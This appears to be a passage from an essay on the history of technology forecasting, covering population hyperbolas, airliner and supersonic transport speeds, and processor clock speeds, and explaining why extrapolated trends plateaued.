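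Broderick dismissed the speed curve as an idle line through four or five unrelated histories. That is a little harsh, since any envelope curve joins different technologies, and the Air Force officers may have made a good forecast with this one. But Stine's data included few changes of vehicle, at intervals ranging from decades to thousands of years, so he had little basis for dating the next one. According to Broderick, Stine left his most extravagant trends out of his 1986 sequel.

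The novelist Robert Heinlein believed in accelerating progress but did not extrapolate the speed curve to infinity. The fantasy magazine Black Gate describes a 1952 essay in which he drew human achievement, including transport, as an ever-steeper curve. He nevertheless listed faster-than-light travel among the things that people would not achieve by 2000.

### Forecasts that were too low

Experts who relied on judgment rather than curves made large errors in the other direction. The introduction to Stine's essay collects several forecasts from around the time of Sputnik. I. M. Levitt, director of the Fels Planetarium in Philadelphia, published his in *The New York Times* soon after the launch. *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions at the start of 1958 and again two years later.

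| Forecast | First crewed flight in space | Space station | People on the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt, soon after Sputnik | 1968 | 1980 | about 2000 |
| *Look*, start of 1958 | 1970–1980 (orbit) | | 1990s |
| Stine, about 1958 | 1967 (orbit) | 1970 | |
| *Look*, January 1960 | by end of 1961 (orbit) | 1970 | 1967–1969 |
| Actual | April 1961 (orbit) | April 1971 | July 1969 |

Levitt's forecast for reaching the Moon was thirty years too late, even though he was more used to thinking about space than almost anyone. Two years later, *Look* got the date right. It published its new timetable more than a year before President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing, so the improvement did not come from an official schedule. Stine later criticised other people for caution, but his own forecast, made in about 1958, put the first person in orbit six years too late. These examples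 are a selection, which the introduction uses to show that even the most optimistic forecasts fell short of events.

The aeronautical engineer Francis Clauser thought such caution was habitual. In *Conservatives* (1967), a passage from a National Academy of Sciences study, he says that people who check old forecasts of aircraft speed, engine power or radar range invariably find them too low. He argues that engineers see the problems in front of them so clearly that they imagine a natural barrier, and expect progress to level off as a biological population does when it comes into balance with its environment.

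Clauser's explanation is plausible and fits the aircraft case well, since an engineer who knew the limits of propellers could easily have underestimated jets. But he gives no count of forecasts, and the period he looked back on favours his conclusion. While a trend continues, every forecast that it will soon flatten looks too low. Someone who predicted an imminent plateau in the airspeed record every year from 1920 would have been wrong for decades and then right from 1965. Clauser made his complaint in 1967, and the main record has risen only 6% since then.

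By 1984 the speed record had stood for eight years, so forecasters could test their methods on a series that included a plateau. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) presented eight forecasting models and evaluated their performance, but its abstract does not name a best model. The use of eight models for one quantity shows how little agreement there was on the shape of the curve, even after the record had stopped rising.

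### World population and 13 November 2026

Population was also on Stine's list of accelerating trends, and it is the subject of the best-known hyperbolic forecast. The biological population in Clauser's comparison follows a logistic curve, as fruit flies in a bottle do. In their 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different. People communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of its environment, and its percentage growth rate may rise with its size. In their model, the population N grows at the absolute rate

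dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. If k is close to 1, this is hyperbolic growth. Their fit to past population gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The year 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The stated margin of error was 5.5 years either way.

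In July 1987, for example, 39.35 years remained. That number raised to the power 0.99 is 37.9, so the formula gives a population of 179/37.9, or 4.7 billion. The table below compares the formula's mid-year results with actual figures.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 54 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 480 |

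The first three actual figures are milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Yakovenko gives the 2023 figure, and the last is a United Nations estimate from WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The stated margin of error does not account for the formula's overestimate. Even with the date of infinity moved to 2032, the end of that margin, and the other values unchanged, the formula gives 31 billion for 2026.

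The 1960 paper supported its date with a kind of backtest. It claimed that, with the population data available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own accuracy at about ten years. The errors shrink partly because each later forecaster had less time left to predict. As a share of the time remaining, they are about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about a seventh for Napoleon and the 1960 paper. More importantly, the backtest assumed that growth would continue in the same way, so it could test only how well past data located the date of infinity under that assumption.

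Demographers and mathematicians attacked the paper at once. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), critics called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, but for decades the equation forecast population better than most experts did. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists follow-ups, including his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

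The title was accurate, since the population in 1987 was 6% above the formula's figure. But between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by an average of 1.7% a year, slower than the formula's 2.2%. It stayed ahead only because it had started the period 12% above the curve. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Popular Science that the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. According to SciTechDaily, the population did not drop below the curve until about 1993. For some thirty years after growth stopped accelerating, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was succeeding.

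Population growth slowed because larger populations had not been causing it in the way the model assumed. Better nutrition, sanitation and medicine had increased growth by keeping more children alive. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that people had not started having many more children. Death rates can fall only so far, and when most children survive, families tend to have fewer. Education and work for women, access to contraception and the move to cities reduced births further. The average number of children per woman fell from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to WNOZ.

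Von Foerster and his colleagues had considered this way out, but they expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to arrange. They wrote that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, with little more than two children per family. SciTechDaily reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. China and India used coercion to reduce births, but Spears thinks birth rates there would probably have fallen without it. The world's population is still growing because people are living longer and the large generations born earlier are now having children.

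Other researchers have since fitted new hyperbolas. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette moved the date at which the curve reaches infinity to 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko's fit to the years from 1700 to 2000 gives 2030. He finds that a single hyperbola does not describe the earlier data, because growth became about four times as fast around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. By his account, the 1960 curve combined two periods in which growth had different causes, much as Stine's curve combined horses and rockets.

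The world's population has fallen below Yakovenko's hyperbola too, so he adds a term that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its estimate for 2026 is already above Yakovenko's peak, although he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

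## Airliner speed and the supersonic transport

An airspeed record takes one aircraft, a selected crew and a few minutes of fast flying, but an airline has to sustain its cruising speed for hours every day at a price passengers will pay. Airliner cruising speed rose along with the record until the first jets, then almost stopped rising while the record was still climbing.

*Technological Change in Transport* (Harris, 1979) lists the cruising speeds of leading airliners from 1926 to 1959. The table below adds three later airliners and the year the official airspeed record first exceeded each speed.

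| In service | Airliner | Cruising speed (mph) | Seats | Record first above this speed | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Ford Trimotor | 120 | 14 | 1913 | 13 |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 180 | 28 | 1920 | 16 |
| 1946 | Lockheed L-049 | 310 | 50 | 1928 | 18 |
| 1951 | Douglas DC-6B | 315 | 66 | 1928 | 23 |
| 1959 | Boeing 707-320 | 545 | 144 | 1945 | 14 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747-100 | 560 | 366 | 1945 | 25 |
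| 1976 | Concorde | 1,340 | 100 | 1958 | 18 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787-8 | 560 | 242 | 1945 | 66 |

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952 and flew at about 450 mph, but crashes grounded it two years later. The 707 and its rival, the Douglas DC-8, then made jet travel common.

From 1926 to 1959, cruising speed grew by 4.7% a year, doubling every 15 years. Extending that trend gives 1,190 mph for 1976 and reaches Concorde's speed in about 1979, so Concorde arrived slightly ahead of the trend. For 2026, the same trend gives about 11,800 mph. Airliners still cruise at about 560 mph, and since Concorde retired in 2003, the fastest airliners in service have been less than half as fast as the fastest in 1976. In 1977, Concorde flew from New York to London in just under three and a half hours, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), and the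 journey now takes around seven.

### Military speeds as a leading indicator

In the 1960s, forecasters had a method that seemed safer than extending a single curve, called the precursor method and associated with the US Air Force planner Ralph Lenz. A forecaster finds a trend that leads the one of interest, measures the lag between them, and uses the earlier trend to predict the later one. Combat aircraft were an obvious precursor for transports, since air forces paid for engines that airlines later adopted. *Net Technical Assessment* (Hawxhurst 1974), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, describes this spread of military capability into commercial markets as common. It reprints a chart by the forecaster Robert Ayres with separate trend lines for combat aircraft and transports, both running to 2000.

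The method is attractive because aircraft have already reached the speeds it predicts. A rough version uses the official airspeed record in place of combat aircraft speeds. Each large increase in airliner speed up to 1959 came 13 to 18 years after the record had passed the same speed. A forecaster who applied that range in 1965 would have expected an airliner as fast as Concorde between 1971 and 1976, and Concorde entered service in 1976. The forecaster would also have expected a Mach 2.7 airliner (about 1,780 mph) between 1978 and 1983. Applying the same range to the last airspeed record, 2,193 mph in 1976, gives an airliner at that speed between 1989 and 1994, but neither airliner appeared.

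The method assumes that the followers will eventually want what the leaders have, and that only time separates them. Hawxhurst notes that people often attribute such a lag to the length of a development cycle, but development time was not the main obstacle to faster airliners. Harris points out that the American B-58 bomber had shown by the mid-1950s that a large aircraft could sustain supersonic flight. An air force will accept fuel bills and noise that an airline cannot, and that difference does not disappear with time.

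### How many supersonic airliners people expected

Britain and France began developing Concorde in 1962, and the United States started its own supersonic transport (SST) program a year later. The Soviet Union built the Tu-144, which carried passengers only until 1978. Concorde's makers advertised a market for 350 aircraft by 1980, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected airlines to buy about 500 American SSTs by 1990. By 1969, according to Harris, sixteen airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes.

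An option reserves a place in the production queue and commits an airline to very little. When Concorde was ready, only Air France and British Airways bought it, and Harris notes that they were contractually committed. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes, and 14 entered airline service. Concorde's development cost £1,096 million. The American project cost $983 million and was abandoned before Boeing completed an aircraft.

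The American design failed partly because its planners tried to improve on Concorde's economics with more speed and about twice as many seats. At Mach 2.7, air brought to a stop against the aircraft reaches about 260°C, compared with 120°C at Concorde's Mach 2, so the design needed titanium, as the Blackbirds had. Boeing also chose wings that could swing back in flight, and their weight helped push the design from just over 600,000 pounds to about 750,000. The government, which was paying for most of the work, demanded a cut to 675,000. Boeing could not meet that limit with swing wings and had to redesign the aircraft. Harris suggests the delay may have given environmentalists and other opponents just enough time to defeat the project in Congress, which ended the funding in 1971.

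Some people had doubted the market from the start. Lundberg (1962) argued that the planned supersonic speeds were close to a "worthwhile cutoff speed", and that passengers would value the time they saved less than they had valued the step from piston aircraft to jets. Flight times support his argument. At cruising speed, a 3,000-mile flight takes 9.5 hours in a DC-6B, 5.5 hours in a 707 and 2.2 hours in Concorde. The 707 saves four hours over the DC-6B, while Concorde saves only another 3.3, despite a much larger increase in speed. Doubling Concorde's speed would save only another 1.1 hours and would not shorten the trip to the airport. Equal percentage gains in speed look identical on a logarithmic graph, but each is worth less to a traveller than the one before.

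Officials remained optimistic about supersonic transports after the American project ended. Business Jet Traveler's *British/French Concorde* (2018) revisits an old NASA outlook that gave 1995 as the target date for a second supersonic transport, much larger than Concorde.

### Drag, fuel and the sonic boom

As an airliner approaches the speed of sound, the air flowing over its wings becomes supersonic in places, shock waves form, and drag climbs steeply. Harris describes a sharp drop in aerodynamic efficiency between Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.3. Engines become more efficient at higher speeds and recover some of the loss, so designers who wanted to go faster had to jump from Mach 0.8 to about Mach 2, rather than increase speed in modest steps as they could with size. Extended to 1965, the trend line from 1926 to 1959 reaches about Mach 1.1, where an airliner would have had the drag of supersonic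 flight without much of the added speed.

Even at Mach 2, flying takes more thrust. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the ratio of lift to drag determines how hard the engines must push. That ratio was about 7 for Concorde at Mach 2 and about 17 for the 747 at Mach 0.85. For every 100,000 pounds of aircraft, Concorde therefore needed about 14,300 pounds of thrust and the 747 about 5,900. The fuel burned per mile is

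fuel per mile = weight × c / (speed × lift-to-drag ratio)

where c is the fuel an engine burns per hour for each pound of thrust. With c at about 1.2 for Concorde and 0.62 for the 747, Concorde burned 12.8 pounds of fuel per mile for each 100,000 pounds of its weight, and the 747 burned 6.5. Speed helps, because a faster aircraft spends less time on each mile, but here it made up for only part of the extra drag. Harris says that overall efficiency at Mach 2 approaches the level at Mach 0.8. That is generous to Concorde when the comparison is with a 747, though closer to the truth for the first jets, whose engines burned more fuel.

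Airlines care about fuel per seat, and on that measure the gap was wider:

- Concorde held about 119,500 litres of fuel and could carry 100 passengers about 7,200 km. That comes to 16.6 litres per seat for every 100 km.
- A 747-100 held about 183,000 litres and had 366 seats. With the range of 9,800 km listed by Lamb (2009), in *Exploring Commercial Airplane Introduction with Multiple Regression*, it used 5.1 litres per seat for every 100 km.

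Concorde thus used a little over three times as much fuel per seat. This calculation is rough because it divides fuel capacity by stated range and ignores the reserves an aircraft must carry. Using Harris's capacity of 120 to 130 seats for Concorde would lower its figure to about 13 litres, still more than twice the 747's.

The 747 also produced more seat-miles an hour when flying full at cruising speed, about 205,000 compared with 134,000 for Concorde and 78,000 for the 707. Boeing achieved the larger gain by building a bigger aircraft that flew at about the same speed as the 707. Harris adds that the market was moving towards cheap mass travel, and that rising fuel costs in the 1970s hurt supersonic aircraft most.

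Noise restrictions then ruled out supersonic flight on many routes where speed would have been useful. A supersonic aircraft's shock waves travel with it, so people hear a sonic boom all along its path, not only where it first passes Mach 1. In 1973 the FAA banned civil flights above Mach 1 over US land. Concorde could fly supersonically over the Atlantic but had to slow down over the United States, and its fuel consumption limited it to transatlantic distances. Airlines could therefore find few routes where Concorde's speed would justify its cost.

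### What improved instead of speed

Speed was only part of the progress in airliners. By Harris's figures, the number of seat-miles one aircraft could produce in a year rose from 1.8 million for the Trimotor to 250 million for the 707-320, a factor of 139. Higher speed contributed a factor of 4.5, more seats a factor of 10, and more flying hours a factor of 3.

After jets took over, overall progress slowed but did not stop. At Canada's two largest airlines, productivity grew by 5.3% a year from 1960 to 1971 and by 2.7% a year from 1970 to 1976. Harris reports that much of the gain went into lower costs and fares. In 1979 he argued, with qualifications, that airliners had not reached a plateau. He expected engineers to turn to fuel, maintenance, noise and safety, with no single innovation as important as the jet engine.

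That forecast has held up well. New airliners burn roughly 40% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1970. Inflation-adjusted US fares have fallen by about half since the late 1970s, partly because of deregulation. Worldwide, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight has fallen more than thirtyfold since the 1970s. A forecaster who tracked only cruising speed would have missed these improvements, much as one who tracked only chip clock speed would have missed later gains in computing.

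Lamb, in a student paper on forecasting, examined two other measures that kept rising. The range of new long-haul airliners grew from 9,205 km for a DC-8 in 1965 to 17,370 km for a Boeing 777 in 2006. The share of composite materials in the structure rose from nothing to 25% in the Airbus A380 of 2007. She fitted a formula that predicts an airliner's year of introduction from these two figures. In a backtest on eight aircraft left out of the fit, its predictions were off by an average of 4.6 years.

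The formula did well in the backtest, but for the next generation its dates were too late for one aircraft and too early for another. Boeing planned to make half of the 787's structure from composites, which the formula did not predict until about 2035, but the 787 entered service in 2011. For an updated 747 that arrived at about the same time, the formula gives 1999. Past progress was a poor guide to both designs because the 787 made a sudden jump in the use of composites, and the updated 747 kept an old fuselage for commercial reasons.

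### Supersonic passenger flight in late 2026

The FAA is revising the noise rule that kept supersonic airliners off overland routes. In June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, which required the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, as National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) describes. The FAA missed that date and published a proposed rule on 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom raised the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot. According to Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026), operators would have to show through measurements, modelling or other methods that they could meet the limit, and the FAA would have to agree before they flew.

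The proposal covers only cruising flight. The FAA still has to set noise standards for take-off and landing, and it aims to finish both sets of rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow boomless flights, but the Senate had not voted on it as of the end of June.

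Aircraft could meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so a weak shock wave bends upwards as it descends and may never reach the surface. In still, standard air, this works up to about 760 mph, or Mach 1.15 at cruising height. That is 36% faster than today's airliners and would save about 70 minutes on a 2,500-mile flight across the United States. But this speed is within the range where Harris describes a sharp loss of aerodynamic efficiency, so quiet overland flight would remove the legal obstacle but not the fuel penalty.

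NASA is testing another approach with the X-59, an experimental aircraft whose long, thin shape should soften the boom into a thump. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and first exceeded Mach 1 on 5 June 2026, according to NASA (2026). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions planned for flights over American communities. UNIAN's *У США побудують новий "Конкорд* (2026) reports that it has since reached Mach 1.53. NASA expects a perceived loudness of about 75 decibels, compared with more than 100 for Concorde, according to OKDIARIO's *NASA’s silent X-59 breaks the sound barrier for the first time*. The June flight to Mach 1.1 could not test this estimate because the chase plane's own booms drowned out the X-59. The community flights are meant to give regulators evidence of how much noise people will accept.

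The American company Boom Supersonic is developing Overture, an airliner that would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, or about 1,100 mph. Its small demonstrator, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025 and soon afterwards flew supersonically without an audible boom on the ground. The XB-1 used second-hand military engines, but Boom is building its own engine for Overture because Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and other large engine makers declined to join. The core of that engine first ran on 21 November 2026, and New Atlas reports that Boom expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027.

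The financing is uncertain too. FlightGlobal's *Boom Supersonic pivots to power generation before Overture development* reports that in December 2025 Boom decided to sell the same core first in gas turbines for AI data centres and use the revenue for Overture. The launch customer for the turbines had ordered 29 for $1.25 billion, but that deal collapsed in September 2026. Boom counts 130 orders and pre-orders for the airliner, but the history of Concorde's 74 options calls for some caution about that total. The chief executive of United Airlines, one of the customers, has called the original 2029 date for entering service unworkable, and Boom's founder has conceded a delay of up to two years, according to Estado de Minas' *O projeto de avião supersônico de passageiros da Boom Supersonic* (2026). If Overture enters service in 2031, it will fly about 240 mph slower than Concorde did in 1976.

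## Processor clock speed and transistor counts

Airliners kept improving after their speed levelled off, and so did computer processors after their clock speed levelled off around 2005. A processor consists of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and works in steps timed by an internal clock. Its clock speed is the number of steps per second, so a 1 GHz processor takes a billion steps each second. For more than thirty years, transistor counts and clock speeds both rose exponentially. Then clock speeds almost stopped rising, while transistor counts kept rising.

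| Year | Processor | Transistors | Clock speed (MHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,250 | 0.74 |
| 1978 | Intel 8086 | 29,000 | 5 |
| 1985 | Intel 386 | 275,000 | 16 |
| 1993 | Intel Pentium | 3.1 million | 66 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 1,500 |
| 2004 | Intel Pentium 4, later version | 125 million | 3,800 |
| 2010 | Intel Core i7-980X | 1.17 billion | 3,330 |
| 2024 | Apple M4 | 28 billion | about 4,400 |

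From 1971 to 2004, the transistor count doubled every 2.1 years and the clock speed every 2.7 years. Over the next two decades, the count doubled every 2.6 years, while the clock speed rose by 16% in total. Intel's Core i9-14900KS of 2024 can reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, although its base speed is 3.2 GHz. Even counting bursts, the increase since 2004 is 63%.

Clock speeds had flattened earlier, in the mid-1980s, but they rose rapidly again once chipmakers had switched to a different type of transistor (Gelsinger, 2001, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*). A forecaster who declared a lasting plateau then would have been about twenty years early. From 1989 to 2002, clock speed doubled about every two years. Had that rate continued, processors would now run at over 12,000 GHz.

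### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He tracked the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the lowest-cost number at 50 and said it had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years and the number to reach 65,000 in 1975. It actually doubled nine times in that decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so his prediction of a thousandfold rise was too high by a factor of about two.

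Moore, by then at Intel, revised the forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had increased density by a factor of 32. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but the total was about 65,000-fold. The remaining factor of 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. That surface was now nearly full, and he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four.

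A 640-fold increase in sixteen years is a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that the doubling time would be two years by the end of the 1970s, and this became the usual form of Moore's law. Annual doubling from 65,000 components in 1975 gives more than 4 trillion in 2001, while doubling every two years gives about 530 million. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001) lists memory chips with 540 million bits for 2001. The data up to 1975 lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale and showed no sign of a slowdown. Moore predicted the slowdown because he knew which of the three factors was running out.

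### Forecasts of 10 GHz and more

In 1989 Intel engineers, including Pat Gelsinger, extended twenty years of data and predicted that processors would exceed 250 MHz in 2000. The Pentium 4 reached 1,500 MHz that year. In 2001 Gelsinger recalled this underestimate and made a much bolder forecast for 2010.

Intel made many such forecasts in those years. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that the company planned to make 10 GHz chips within five to ten years. Intel (2001) said its chips would approach 20 GHz in about 2007, and six months later a company researcher mentioned 20 to 25 GHz (Route Fifty, *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips*, 2001). In March 2002, Gelsinger expected the typical desktop computer of 2010 to run at 30 GHz (Route Fifty, *Intel exec*, 2002). Later that year, he told a Tokyo audience to expect 15 GHz, according to IT World Canada.

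Hundreds of engineers agreed on more cautious targets for the whole industry in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Design & Reuse (2001) gives the figures from the 1999 edition, and *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) gives those from the 2001 edition. The last column of the table shows the highest base speed of any desktop chip Intel had sold by the target year.

| Forecast made | Target year | Forecast (GHz) | Highest sold by then (GHz) | Source |
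|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | over 0.25 | 1.5 | Gelsinger |
| Roadmap, 1999 | 2005 | 4.15 | 3.8 | Design & Reuse |
| Intel, December 2000 | 2005–2010 | 10 | 3.8 | Bekker |
| Intel, February 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 | 3.8 | Gelsinger |
| Intel, June 2001 | about 2007 | almost 20 | 3.8 | Intel |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2007 | 6.7 | 3.8 | Kahng |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 | 3.8 | Kahng |
| Roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 | 4.0 | Kahng |
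| Intel, March 2002 | 2010 | 30 | 3.8 | Route Fifty |
| Intel, late 2002 | 2010 | 15 | 3.8 | IT World Canada |

The 1999 roadmap's clock speed figure for 2005 was only 9% too high. Its successor raised that figure to 5.2 GHz, so the industry became more optimistic just before clock speeds plateaued.

Some forecasts were lower, and one of them came closer for 2008 than any of Intel's promises. In September 2001, Rusu (2001), an Intel engineer, showed a roadmap table that put the clock speed across a whole chip at 2.0 GHz in 2004 and 2.7 GHz in 2008. These figures looked far too low by late 2004, when Intel was selling 3.8 GHz chips, but the fastest new desktop chips of 2008 ran at 3.3 GHz.

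Gelsinger also forecast that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and perform a trillion operations per second. The transistor forecast was right, as the Core i7-980X shows. Chips also reached a trillion operations per second, but these were graphics chips. AMD's Radeon HD 5870, which went on sale in 2009, could perform 2.7 trillion simple calculations per second at a clock speed of just 0.85 GHz.

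Forecasts from this period can still be mistaken for data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, combines historical figures for 1976 to 1999 with roadmap projections for 2001 to 2016. Nobody made the processors projected in the second half of the curve.

### Power and the end of voltage scaling

A chip uses most of its switching power to charge and discharge its transistors and wires. That power is

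P = C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit stores per volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Nearly all of it turns into heat.

Each new generation of manufacturing shrank a transistor's dimensions to about 0.7 times their previous size. Its area fell to 0.49 and its capacitance to 0.7, and it could switch 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also fell to 0.7, the power per transistor, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, fell to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Twice as many transistors could therefore fit in the same area and produce the same total heat. Moore had pointed out in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area, and Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the full rule in 1974.

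The table shows how power changes when the voltage falls by less. Its last column uses the historical rates in ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001).

| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed | Industry practice before 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
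| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Chipmakers had thus been able to double the power per unit area for years because they had started from a low level. The 386 used about two watts, while desktop processors used 75 to 100 watts by late 2002, according to IT World Canada.

Clock speed had historically doubled with each generation. Faster transistors contributed a factor of 1.4, and dividing the work into shorter steps contributed another 1.4. The roadmap measures the length of a step in simple switching delays, and this had fallen from 32 to 26 in one generation. Below about 16, a processor can no longer finish an ordinary addition in one step. The roadmap concluded that clock speeds would soon stop doubling with each generation, and Kahng, who chaired its design group, repeated this in his slides. But the roadmap still assumed that transistors would keep getting faster by 17% a year.

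That assumption depended on lower voltages. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and it switches slowly unless the supply voltage is well above that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers also have to lower the threshold. But a transistor with a low threshold never switches off completely. At room temperature, the current that leaks through it rises by up to ten times for every 60 millivolts the threshold is lowered. This leakage comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so making the transistor smaller does not remove it.

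According to Kahng's figures, the roadmap called for the supply voltage to fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and the threshold voltage from 190 millivolts to 3 millivolts. Lowering the threshold that much multiplies leakage by up to about 1,300. The roadmap allowed for a thousandfold increase.

Voltage stopped falling soon after the roadmap appeared. The first Pentium ran at 5 volts in 1993 and the first Pentium 4 at 1.7 volts, according to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. MCPmag's *Intel Completes 0.13-Micron Process Technology* (2000) reported that the next manufacturing process used 1.3 volts or less. Desktop processors still need more than one volt at full speed.

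Intel's forecasters knew about the problem. In the paper containing his 20 to 30 GHz forecast, Gelsinger also warned that power would become "a limiting factor" and that "business as usual" would not work. In a November 2001 announcement, Intel blamed leakage and heat. But according to Martell's *Intel Claims World's Smallest, Fastest Transistor*, Gerald Marcyk, Intel's head of components research, told reporters that the processors of 2007 would use less power than those already on sale. The company expected new materials and designs to solve the problem. A better insulating layer arrived in 2007 and greatly reduced one kind of leakage, but it could not remove the leakage through transistors that were switched off.

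### More cores and specialised chips

In October 2004 Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. A month earlier its president, Paul Otellini, had presented chips with two or more processors, called cores, as a turning point for the industry, according to Intel's *Keynote Transcript*.

The power formula explains the appeal of more cores. The 2001 roadmap gives the example of two cores that each run at half the speed and voltage of a single core. Together they could do the same work with a quarter of the power. Most of this saving disappears once voltage can barely be reduced. A more realistic design might reduce both speed and voltage by 15%, which cuts each core's power by 39%. Two such cores use 23% more power than the original core and can do 70% more work.

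They can do so only if the work divides into parts that run at the same time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from n cores as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel.

| Share of work that can run in parallel | 8 cores | 64 cores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 7.9 | 60 |

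A web server that answers thousands of separate requests belongs near the bottom of the table, and a program in which each step needs the result of the last belongs near the top. For ordinary programs, progress slowed a great deal. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) reports that processor performance on a standard set of programs grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3% after that. Performance still grew faster than clock speed, because designers found ways to do more in each clock cycle.

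Chips also began to contain more transistors than they could run at full speed without overheating, a problem called dark silicon. Designers used some of the extra transistors for circuits that do only one kind of job, such as decoding video. According to the 2001 roadmap, such circuits could be up to 10,000 times as power-efficient as a general-purpose processor. Google's Tensor Processing Unit is a chip that runs neural networks but is useless for most other software. In 2017 Google reported that it ran them 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its time, at a clock speed of 0.7 GHz.

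### Why transistor counts kept growing

Moore's law is an envelope curve over many manufacturing techniques. Chipmakers replaced the type of transistor in the 1980s, stretched the silicon to make transistors faster in 2003, changed the insulating layer in 2007 and began building transistors as upright fins around 2011. Engineers usually had several candidates for the next step well in advance. Kahng's slides from 2002 already list fin-shaped transistors among the alternatives. Stine, who extended the speed curve in 1961, had no candidate to replace the rocket.

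Growth in transistor counts became harder to sustain. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate by the research effort behind it, which they estimated from company research spending adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Transistor counts grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but the effort needed to sustain that rate rose eighteenfold. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell by about 7% a year. The exact figure depends on which companies and research spending they included, but the decline is hardly in doubt. In 2001, Gelsinger put the cost of a modern chip factory at well over $2 billion, and the most advanced now cost around $20 billion.

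Transistor counts kept rising because chip sales grew fast enough to pay for the extra research. A curve fitted to the counts leaves out this funding, so the trend looks like a property of the technology. In aviation, by contrast, nobody was willing to pay for a faster successor to the SR-71.

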